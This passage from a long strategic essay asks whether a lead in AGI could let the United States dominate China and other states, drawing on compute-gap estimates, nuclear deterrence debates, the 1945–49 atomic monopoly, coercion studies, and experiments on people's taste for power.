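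They disagreed much less about states. Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano as accepting that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily. He added that this would tend to happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. For a race between the United States and China, this agreement matters more than their dispute about companies.

### The American lead in late 2026

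Chinese models came close to American ones in performance in 2026. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%.

Such percentages are hard to interpret. If two models score 94 and 97 on a test, the better one may be only slightly more capable, or it may be far more capable and the test too easy to show it. Estimates in months are easier to compare with the arguments about dominance. Mozilla estimates that Chinese models anyone can download are four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. These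 figures are all below the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants to lock in.

The gap in computing power is much wider and will probably last longer. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China overall, and Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He thinks this might make the American lab's research only about 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of experiments and AI researchers doesn't double the speed of progress.

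The research group Epoch AI has studied whether China can close this gap with its own chips. Using satellite images, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. (Nvidia sells chips to much of the world, so the comparison overstates the gap between the two countries.)

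If nothing leaked, an American lab working 1.9 times as fast would pull ahead by nearly 11 months' worth of Chinese progress every year. The measured gap hasn't widened nearly that fast. Perhaps chips matter less for research than Parrack thinks, or America's advantage in chips is too recent to show its full effect. Chinese labs have probably also made up much of the difference by copying.

### Copying and theft

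Parekh describes three ways Chinese companies used American technology to help them keep up: they used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and trained their models on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation. In November 2026, the US government and American labs moved to block all three. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result.

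Distillation helps a follower reproduce what a released model can do, but it doesn't reveal how to build the next one. Stealing research secrets would help with that. Stealing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would give the thief the whole model, and if the model could do AI research, the thief could also use it to build a successor. Parrack warns that distillation or theft could erase much or all of the American lead overnight, and that the leading labs are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. But a thief with fewer chips could run far fewer copies of the model.

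A lab could prevent distillation by keeping its best model for its own research. It would then lose the income from selling access, which is the cost Christiano had in mind, but it might gain more from faster research. If labs did this, comparisons of released models would understate the real lead.

### Faster progress in pretraining

A lead of a few months is worth more when progress is speeding up. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before it is trained to carry out tasks. He acknowledged that publishing the record would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

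In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data came from OpenAI's tests of 13 models on its own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This may be an early sign that AI is speeding up its own development, but there is also a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It may then have fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the improvement could slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

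Other measurements don't clearly show the same jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader AI capability indices have no matching break in their trends. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve problems. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

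Progress in AI has probably accelerated, but the loss data come from American companies and can't show whether the United States is pulling away from China. If Chinese labs copy each advance a few months later, they speed up too.

### What would settle the question

If the restrictions of November 2026 hold and Chinese models are still only about four months behind at the end of 2027, China's own research and whatever copying remains must be enough to offset a large shortage of chips. If the lag instead grows to a year or more, copying had probably made the American advantage in chips look less important than it was.

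A follower can stay the same amount of time behind while the gap in what the two sides can do becomes enormous, as the growth example shows. Researchers would therefore have to measure capability as well as time, ideally by testing American and Chinese models on the same unseen text and difficult tasks. They would also have to include models that the labs use only internally.

The most important signs supporting Davidson's argument would be economic. The leader's share of world output would have to rise towards half, or an alliance that already had half would have to stop selling its best technology to everyone else. Faster growth in the AI industry would not be enough if the robots and factories spread around the world.

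It is harder to find out whether Sytsma's *a* is positive. METR's *Notes* describes a July 2026 paper that models whether AI's help with AI research could make progress keep accelerating on its own. This depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. If a lab's progress kept accelerating while its chips and staff stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it does. But *a* could still be negative if rivals copied each advance quickly enough, so researchers would need to track the followers' progress as closely as the leader's.

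## Could the leader make its rivals submit?

Even a lead that lasted for decades would bring dominance only if the leader could use it to make rivals obey. Some rivals have nuclear weapons, which can protect a country far weaker than its enemies. In his paper for RAND, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is very dangerous to invade because of its nuclear forces. The United States has thousands more warheads and still can't make the Kim regime give up its own.

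### What a second strike protects

A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) says that deterrence based on this capability was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war.

A country that can launch a nuclear second strike can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing the war. Before nuclear missiles, armies usually had to defeat the enemy's forces first. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and a government whose survival is at stake will usually care more than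 one that hopes to extend its rule.

The leader could therefore dominate a nuclear power by force only by destroying nearly all of that power's weapons in a first strike, or by building defences good enough to make launching them pointless. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written about AI and nuclear deterrence, told Rodriguez that a state whose AI undermined deterrence could become unrivalled in its ability to "threaten, coerce and dominate".

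Without that ability, the leader could still win smaller disputes. Fearon accepts that AGI might help a country seize marginal territory from a nuclear power. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a country should rarely get the chance to coerce a nuclear state with conventional forces, partly because the target can arrange its nuclear forces so that even a limited attack might escalate. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, though, and a leader in AGI might be able to coerce them. It would still not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense as long as a few governments could refuse its demands.

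### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could plan a reliable first strike. The attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. An AI might estimate the chance of success, but its owners would have no good way to check the estimate before risking their cities on it.

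The target could also make the problem harder by adding decoys, keeping its command systems off any network, or moving its forces at random, which an AI can't predict. Fearon considers defence even less promising, because the enemy can send more missiles, use ones that change course, or deliver the weapons by other means. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

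Fearon complains that people can answer every countermeasure by imagining a cleverer AGI. He admits he doesn't know what could be done if the AGI can brainwash or blackmail the enemy's commanders, though he finds that prospect fanciful. He is right that an argument that puts no limits on AGI can't guide policy. But a confident claim that some countermeasure will always turn up is also a guess about technology nobody has seen.

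His argument is weaker on timing. A rival may know how to protect its weapons but still need years to build new submarines or launchers. If the leader's factories could produce sensors and interceptors much faster, the rival might be vulnerable before it finished.

### Could AI make disarming a rival affordable?

By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike was always physically possible but too expensive. He thinks a country with a large lead in AI could afford enough satellites and underwater drones to track submarines and mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop the missiles that survived. More accurate weapons could also have much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral taboo against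 it.

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. The advantage would reverse if the interceptor cost $100,000. That would take a hundredfold cut, but Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware only about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. That might be enough for a leader with a far larger economy, which could match every new missile with an interceptor and still outspend its rival elsewhere.

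Even the tenfold cut is uncertain. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend roughly half to 70% of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would still be 31% to 51% of the present total. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper manufacturing and components. Pimpale thinks they would become cheaper, because much of the price of a specialised part covers design and testing.

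A rival that expected this could build more silos, submarines and launchers, though each might cost more to build than the leader would spend to counter it. It could try to sabotage the leader's AI while the gap was still small. It could also propose a treaty, but Pimpale sees little reason for the leader to accept limits that would help only its rival.

AI also helps the side that is hiding. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point predicts that the old competition between hiders and finders will speed up, with AI producing convincing decoys and feeding false images to the enemy's sensors. A government that can't tell what is real could be too unsure to attack, or so worried about its own forces that it builds many more.

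Fearon has the better argument if the rival's AI is only somewhat worse than the leader's, because the rival can then afford countermeasures and use its AI to design them. Pimpale's argument is stronger if the leader has outgrown everyone else and can build in two years what would take its rival twenty.

### An attack on 600 warheads

Suppose a country has 600 warheads, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker should expect 600 × 0.01 = 6 warheads to survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^600, or about 0.24%, so the attacker would almost certainly face retaliation.

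If missile defence stops 90% of the surviving warheads, the chance of any given warhead getting through falls from 1% to 0.1%.

| Attacker's defences | Warheads expected to get through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.24% |
| Stop 90% of survivors | 0.6 | 55% |
| Stop 99% of survivors | 0.06 | 94% |

Even in the last case, the attacker would face a 6% chance that at least one warhead would get through, and each warhead could destroy a city.

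The calculation assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others', but many of them may depend on the same command system. Suppose the attacker has a 30% chance of cutting off every launch order for long enough to finish the attack. Without any missile defence, the chance of no retaliation then rises from 0.24% to about 30%, even though an average of six warheads are still expected to survive. An AI could therefore help the attacker more by finding one shared weakness than by making every weapon slightly easier to hit.

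Shared weaknesses also threaten the attacker. If all its targeting depends on one sensor network and there is a 5% chance that the network has been fooled, better missiles can't reduce the risk of disaster below about 5%.

Countries can prepare for attacks on their command systems. Fearon expects such attacks to have only a temporary effect unless the attacker also destroys the weapons or overthrows the government. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, which the Modern War Institute says passes launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. These arrangements make attacking a command system less attractive, but they also make false alarms more dangerous.

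The leader might hope to win by threat alone. To be believed, it would probably have to show that it could find the rival's submarines or disrupt its communications. But the rival would learn from a convincing demonstration what it needed to fix. The threat would work best if the rival had no time to fix the weakness, or if the weakness was so basic that knowing about it didn't help.

### The American nuclear monopoly

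The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. It hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating. In September 1945, according to *Atomic Cowboys* (2026), Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull out an atomic bomb if Molotov didn't stop stalling.

Washington also wanted to control how the technology spread. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan at the United Nations. As Brown describes it, an international authority would control dangerous activities such as uranium mining, and the United States would keep its bombs until the whole system was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and made its own proposal the same month. The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* notes that the UN's atomic energy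 commission had still not won Soviet agreement by May 1948.

The atomic monopoly brought the United States prestige and may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it didn't make Stalin obey. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, the historians Craig and Radchenko argue that his policy at first hardened after Hiroshima. During the monopoly he tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built his own bomb.

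One reason is that the American arsenal was small. Department of Energy figures (1993) list 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The numbers were so secret that Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of America's atomic energy law, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes the speech.

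American officers also doubted that the bombs would win a war. In May 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. Assuming that every planned bomb would reach its target, the report estimated that the attacks could kill up to 2.7 million people and would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by themselves bring surrender. It predicted that most Soviet people would become more willing to fight and that the Red Army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly agreed, though they called the psychological conclusions informed opinion on a controversial matter.

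The United States also thought it had more time before the Soviet Union built a bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes an American intelligence report from 1949 that gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested one a few months after the report. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the mathematician John von Neumann and some senior officers had wanted a preventive war before the Soviets had the bomb.

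Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* presents the American atomic monopoly as a chance to create a singleton, which the United States didn't take. The Harmon committee's findings suggest that the chance was smaller than it looks. The United States could have done terrible harm to the Soviet Union, but it could not have stopped the Red Army from taking much of Europe or easily governed a defeated country of that size. Moral objections to a preventive war made the United States even less likely to try.

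The US nuclear monopoly is good evidence that owning the most powerful weapon doesn't automatically make rivals obey. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might also supply the factories, robot soldiers and administrators that the United States lacked. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist writing for Perry World House, doubts that even a new nuclear monopoly would let its owner win everyday disputes. He notes that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. An occupier that could watch everyone and risked no human soldiers might last longer, though fear of AI propaganda could harden resistance to it.

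### How often nuclear threats succeed

Political scientists have tested whether nuclear weapons help countries get what they demand. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) and *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, both use a dataset of 210 threats from 1918 to 2001. In each, one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Both works count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand before the challenger had to use force. The 1990 demand that Iraq leave Kuwait therefore counts as a failure, even though the coalition won the war.

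Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%. After adjusting for the stakes, conventional military power and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated success rates of 29% with nuclear weapons and 41% without them. Chance could explain that difference, so the result suggests that nuclear weapons don't make threats more likely to succeed, but not that they make them less likely to.

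Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear powers make harder demands and found that 51% of their demands concerned territory or a country's leadership, against 72% for other states. A statistical model that also estimated when states make threats gave much the same result. Another difficulty is that a stronger state can ask for more, so its threats may fail as often as anyone else's while it gains more from the ones that work. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, argues that bargaining theory predicts this pattern for conventional power and that this affects what the nuclear results can show.

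In another post on Duck of Minerva, Matthew Kroenig defends his finding that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85% of the cases in the database he used contain no coercive threat.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found that only 6 of the about 50 threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data included a threat to use nuclear weapons. They then searched for all demands since 1945 that were backed by a nuclear threat and found ten. Three plausibly succeeded: the American demands that Japan surrender in 1945 and that Soviet missiles leave Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat in 1969 that helped bring China back to border talks. Ten cases are far too few to give a reliable success rate.

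Downes and Glaser think surprise affects whether a rival submits. A government that knows its opponent has nuclear weapons can back down early, so the ones that stay in a crisis are usually determined. But Japan couldn't have taken the atomic bomb into account when it went to war. A secret breakthrough in AI might shock a rival in the same way, whereas a rival that had watched the leader's progress for years would have had time to give in or prepare.

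These studies are weaker evidence about superintelligence than their size suggests. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that threats work better when the challenger could simply seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at both, because they destroy what they hit and using them would bring worldwide condemnation. AI-controlled drones might seize an island without ruining it, and a cyberattack might turn off a power grid for just a day. By Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasoning, a leader with such tools could be much better at coercion than nuclear powers have been, at least against countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

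### Submission without a war

The leader might also pressure rivals by threatening to cut off AI they have come to rely on, the kind of dependence that Dennis and colleagues warned about. Suppose a country's output is 100, and the leader's AI raises it to 150. If the country keeps its own engineers and computer systems, losing access would take it back to 100. If it has let them go, output might fall to 60. The leader might lose only a few units of subscription income, so the threat would be cheap to carry out. A nuclear response to a cancelled service would also seem far out of proportion.

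Economic pressure has often failed against determined governments. Gill's *Cold War Origins* describes how the United States cut off Lend-Lease, its wartime aid, in 1945, partly in the hope that a ruined Soviet economy would need Western help. Soviet policy in Poland didn't change. Stalin could make his people bear the hardship, and his economy was fairly closed. A modern country that ran its hospitals and factories on foreign AI would be more exposed, but a government that feared blackmail could fund its own systems, even if they were worse. Dependence is therefore more likely to give the leader power over its friends and small neighbours than over its main rival.

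Political influence could work even against a nuclear-armed rival, because nuclear weapons can't protect a government that has decided to comply. A campaign that slowly changed who won elections, or which advisers a ruler trusted, might never create a moment when threatening nuclear war made sense. Fearon, like the Soufan Center, expects AI propaganda to create distrust, and Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests. But the leader might need to persuade or blackmail only a few dozen officials, which seems easier than persuading a nation.

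### What would change the odds

Countries can test only parts of a disarming strike. Navies can use AI to hunt their own submarines, and engineers can compare the price of a new interceptor with that of the missile it has to stop. If submarines stayed hidden from the best sensors and missiles stayed cheaper than interceptors, Fearon's argument would hold up well. The most important results would probably be secret, so outsiders would have to watch what nuclear powers do. A rush to add launchers, or to hand more launch decisions to machines, would suggest that a government feared losing its ability to retaliate, but that fear could be mistaken.

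Evidence on economic and political pressure should be easier to see. If a nuclear-armed rival gave up territory or weapons because the leader threatened to cut off its access to AI, that would show that the ability to launch a second strike was no longer enough to protect the rival's independence. If the rival only gave American software companies better terms, that would be much weaker evidence.

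## Do people and states want control for its own sake?

A country that could make its rivals obey might not want to. If its leaders valued control only because it brings wealth and safety, others could offer them those things directly, and the abundance that AGI might create would make them cheaper to provide. The offer could fail if the leaders also liked being in charge. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in *Power* (1938) that once people and communities are fairly comfortable, they pursue power rather than wealth. If he was right, the abundance that Drexler hopes will calm rivalry could instead leave people freer to compete for power.

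People who refuse to give up control may want to run their own affairs, to run other people's, or simply to win. The difference matters because countries can all run their own affairs at once, but they can't all rule one another. Economists have tried to measure each desire by how much money people will give up to satisfy it.

### Control over one's own affairs

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured what people would pay to control their own earnings. Before taking a quiz, participants estimated how likely they were to answer particular questions correctly, and how likely a partner was to answer others correctly. They then chose whether to bet on themselves or on the partner. Based on their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9%. Overconfidence can't explain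 the difference, because the estimates already include it. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from these bets to keep control.

In the 2012 working paper, which had 108 participants and a $20 prize, this preference depended on how much it lowered the chance of winning. When the two chances of success were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% expected if they cared only about money. When the chances were more than 20 points apart, they almost always took the better bet. Only 18 of the 69 people who followed a consistent rule clearly gave up expected winnings to keep control, and 6 gave them up to avoid it.

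In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied bosses who could keep a decision or delegate it to a subordinate, when the decision affected both people's pay. They found that bosses valued keeping the decision beyond what it earned them. But keeping it gave the boss power over the subordinate and stopped the subordinate from having power over the boss, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell which of the two mattered to the bosses. An outsider has the same difficulty with a state that races to AGI, since winning would both let it rule others and keep others from ruling it.

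Some separate evidence suggests that people fear being ruled. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people preferred that others not affect their pay. It also cites research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly affect the result. This suggests that people who fear having no say may settle for a fairly small say, which is encouraging for anyone designing a settlement between states.

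### Power over others

In *Preferences for Power* (2020), Pikulina and Tergiman tested whether people value power over another person for its own sake. Each participant could leave both players with $12.30, or give up at most $2 for the right to set the other player's pay anywhere between nothing and $16.30.

Some people might pay for this right because they want the other player to have more. To check, Pikulina and Tergiman later offered participants the same results as fixed amounts. For example, someone who had paid $1 and then given the other player $15 now chose between two options: $11.30 for themselves and $15 for the other player, or $12.30 each. Someone who had paid out of kindness should give up the dollar again, while someone who had paid for the power to choose should keep the dollar, because it no longer bought any power.

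Of 288 students, about 28% paid only for the power. The share was about 36% when it included those who also cared about the other player's pay. The 28% would give up more than a tenth of their potential pay for the power, and they used it to choose amounts across almost the whole range. Students who cared about the other player's pay nearly always gave the maximum.

The taste for power nearly disappeared when the recipient was a charity, or when paying meant that a computer would set the other player's pay at random. These students wanted to decide another person's pay themselves. If rulers are like them, commanding millions of AI workers might be a poor substitute for commanding people.

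Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, ran a larger online experiment with 1,800 people in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. They first looked for two ways of paying a pair of strangers that the participant considered equally good, which might be 2,000 points each, or 3,000 for one and 1,400 for the other. The participant could then pay to choose between the two options for a new pair of strangers, or let somebody else choose. Since participants liked both options equally and neither affected their own pay, they could gain only the choice itself by paying.

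Among the 1,514 people for whom Gomez-Martinez and Herz could find two such options, 41.4% paid to choose, 39.8% wouldn't pay either way, and 18.8% paid to avoid choosing. Those who paid to choose gave up an average of 8.2% of their money. Across everyone, including those who paid to avoid choosing, the average was only 2.5%.

### The joy of winning

A person can also enjoy beating others without wanting to tell them what to do afterward. In *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests* (Sheremeta, 2010), groups of four students competed for 120 tokens, worth $2. Spending more tokens raised a student's chance of winning, but nobody got their spent tokens back. If the students had cared only about money, each should have spent 22.5 tokens. They spent 34.1 on average, so the average group spent 136 tokens to win 120.

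Some of this overspending was probably error, since students spent less as they gained experience. But in a version with two rounds, experience didn't reduce overspending in the final round. Sheremeta also ran a contest for a prize of zero, in which anyone who spent a token was certain to lose money and would learn only whether they had won. He concluded that people partly value winning itself.

Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" may express little more than a desire to come first. A leader who mainly wanted that might be satisfied with a famous breakthrough and leave other countries alone, but would still race as hard as one who wanted to rule them.

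### What it would cost to replace control

Taken at face value, the experiments support the case for sharing the gains from AGI. Even the participants who liked power gave up only about a tenth of their money for it. Someone who would give up a tenth of their wealth for power is about as well off with power and a wealth of 90 as with no power and a wealth of 100, so becoming about 11% richer would compensate them for losing power. AGI might make everyone richer by far more than that.

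If the value of wealth grows logarithmically, as Drexler assumes, this percentage stays the same however rich people become. If extra money loses its value to people faster than that, as Russell's remark suggests, the necessary payment rises as a share of their wealth, and no payment may be enough for someone who already has everything money can buy.

A bigger problem is that the people who decide whether to race are not a random sample. Pikulina and Tergiman expect those who value power to be more likely to seek and reach positions of authority. Suppose that 28% of people value power, and that this makes them twice as likely to get through each of four promotions. After the fourth, they would make up about 86% of those remaining. The promotion rate is invented, but fairly weak selection at each step can have a large combined effect. Gomez-Martinez and Herz also found that people who paid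 more for power tended to view rule by strong leaders or the army more favorably and to care less about equality. If such people are more common at the top, a government may value control much more than its citizens do.

The experiments could also miss the most extreme tastes. Pikulina and Tergiman never charged more than $2, or about 16% of a player's $12.30, so a student willing to pay everything looked the same as one who would pay no more than that. The choices were also private, whereas a president or chief executive is recognized for having power. *Allure of Power* (2025) treats this recognition as a separate attraction, alongside deciding who gets what and having discretion over how much. On the other hand, nobody in these experiments could fight back. The prospect of bombs, sanctions or an uprising would presumably deter some people who would pay a dollar to set a stranger's wages.

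Even if people want control for its own sake, states may not. A dictator's personal taste for power may matter a great deal, but the members of a cabinet or politburo have to agree with one another. In one laboratory experiment, teams that reached decisions smoothly put little or no value on keeping a decision for themselves, while teams that quarrelled put a very high value on it. So adding up the members' individual tastes may not predict what a government will do.

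A state might also seek control even if nobody in it enjoys power. Rendall and colleagues note that states that don't prioritize power are likely to lose influence to those that do. Over time, the most influential states could be those that act as if they loved power, whatever their leaders feel. Experiments on individuals can't detect this selection among states, and paying leaders wouldn't remove it.

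### OpenAI's founders and the fear of a dictator

OpenAI's founders quarrelled over control years before anyone was close to building AGI. In 2017 they concluded they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and began negotiating over who would run it. One of them, Elon Musk, wanted to be chief executive and to have initial control of the company.

That September, two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, warned Musk in an email that his terms could leave him with absolute control over AGI. The email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By their account, he had said that he didn't want such control, but also that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he disliked the job. They also asked Sam Altman, who is now OpenAI's chief executive, why that title mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he'd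 had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

If the account is accurate, Musk's wish for everyone to know who was in charge sounds like a wish for recognition, which neither safety nor profit would satisfy. But the account comes from people who were negotiating against him, and Musk had said that his control would soon be diluted. He also had a defensive motive, because he was afraid that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, would create an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear.

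Sutskever and Brockman responded by looking for a structure in which nobody, including Musk, could become a dictator. Someone who only feared being ruled should gladly accept such a structure if it would work. Musk could reasonably have doubted that it would, since no arrangement inside OpenAI could restrain DeepMind. Someone with that doubt may demand control for purely defensive reasons, but the demand will look like ambition to everyone else.

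### What officials seem to want

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security and found both hopes of leading and fears of a rival. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, thought getting there first mattered most. Fitch imagined a country quietly using AI to put fusion power on the grid or develop a $500 electric car, and said that such a country "can own the economy of the world". This is mostly a hope of getting rich, though an economy that large could also bring a good deal of control.

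Many of the others talked about danger, often that authoritarian governments could use AI to watch their citizens, suppress dissent and manipulate people into supporting a war. Anne Neuberger worried that enemies could use AI to find Americans through patterns in how they operate. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Nobody interviewed was confident of predicting how AI would affect international security.

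These interviews suggest that fear and confusion are more common than a settled plan to rule other countries. But they are weak evidence that officials don't want to rule other countries, because few would admit it in an interview that an AI company was going to publish.

Actions are harder to fake than words, and American actions have been mixed. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, at one point letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that wanted dominance above all else would hardly have let its main rival buy chips that could help it catch up. By November 2026 the United States was tightening its restrictions again, which is consistent with either fear or ambition.

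There is less evidence on China's aims. CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concluded that the best description was a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is moving up the government's AI priorities, but Chinese developers don't treat it as their guiding goal the way Silicon Valley does, and CNAS thinks they may never do so. Rendall and colleagues also see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race.

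This is decent evidence that China is not yet staking everything on AGI, but weak evidence of whether China wants control over others. A government could want to dominate its neighbours with ships and trade while taking little interest in AGI, or it could pursue AGI at full speed only to raise living standards. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race might also lead China to start racing. China would then be racing out of fear, but Americans would probably take this as proof that it had wanted to dominate them all along.

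In May 2026, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. We would expect two frightened governments to talk, but an ambitious government might also want talks as a way to slow its rival down.

### Telling ambition from fear

The most direct test would be a credible offer of safety without power, such as a halt that inspectors could verify on both sides. An ambitious government should refuse it, but a frightened one might also refuse because it didn't trust the inspectors, so we would learn more from how a government bargains than from its answer. It is probably afraid if it asks for more inspections and stronger guarantees, but if it accepts every guarantee and then demands an exemption for itself, it probably wants something other than safety.

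A second test is what a government does when the threat recedes. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's advance. If AI turned out to improve gradually, or a rival fell years behind, a government that had been racing out of fear could safely slow down. Slowing down would be good evidence that fear was the motive, but continuing to race would be weaker evidence of ambition, because a lead in AI also brings economic benefits.

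Private records could reveal more than public statements, as the founders' emails did, but governments usually keep theirs secret for decades. Researchers could get evidence much sooner by repeating the experiments on power with legislators, military officers and chief executives, using larger sums and making some of the choices public. If they paid no more for power than students do, the worry about selection would be much less serious.

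The same researchers could separate fear from ambition by having the participant, a rival or a neutral stranger make a decision that affects the participant. The amount participants would pay to have the stranger decide instead of the rival would measure their fear of being ruled by the rival. Any extra they would pay to decide for themselves would measure how much they wanted to be in charge. If they paid mostly to keep the rival from deciding, an agreement that put nobody in charge could give people most of what they wanted from control.

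## Why control over others cannot be paid out as a dividend

There are three reasons to doubt that an agreement that puts nobody in charge would last once one side became strong enough to take charge. Nobody can have power over others unless somebody is subject to it, so growth can't produce enough of it for everyone. The final say over a decision seems impossible to split. And a winner that no longer fears anyone can take back whatever it promised. This last problem matters most because it undermines deals about money as well as control.

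### Nobody rules unless somebody obeys

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in the 1970s that economic growth can't relieve every kind of scarcity. As Claassen (2009) explains, Hirsch distinguished a "material economy" from a "positional economy", whose goods are scarce for social reasons. Pagano, in *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, objects that Hirsch's positional goods include two different kinds. Unspoilt beaches are naturally scarce, but people can still share them equally. Power is scarce because one person can have it only if someone else is subject to it, and Pagano thinks only goods of this kind should be called positional.

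He illustrates the difference with Robinson Crusoe. Alone on his island, Robinson can't have power or status. Once Friday arrives, Robinson's use of a good affects Friday differently depending on the good.

| Kind of good | Robinson | Friday | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | + | + | A path that both men use |
| Private | + | 0 | A fish that Robinson eats |
| Positional | + | − | Robinson's authority over Friday |

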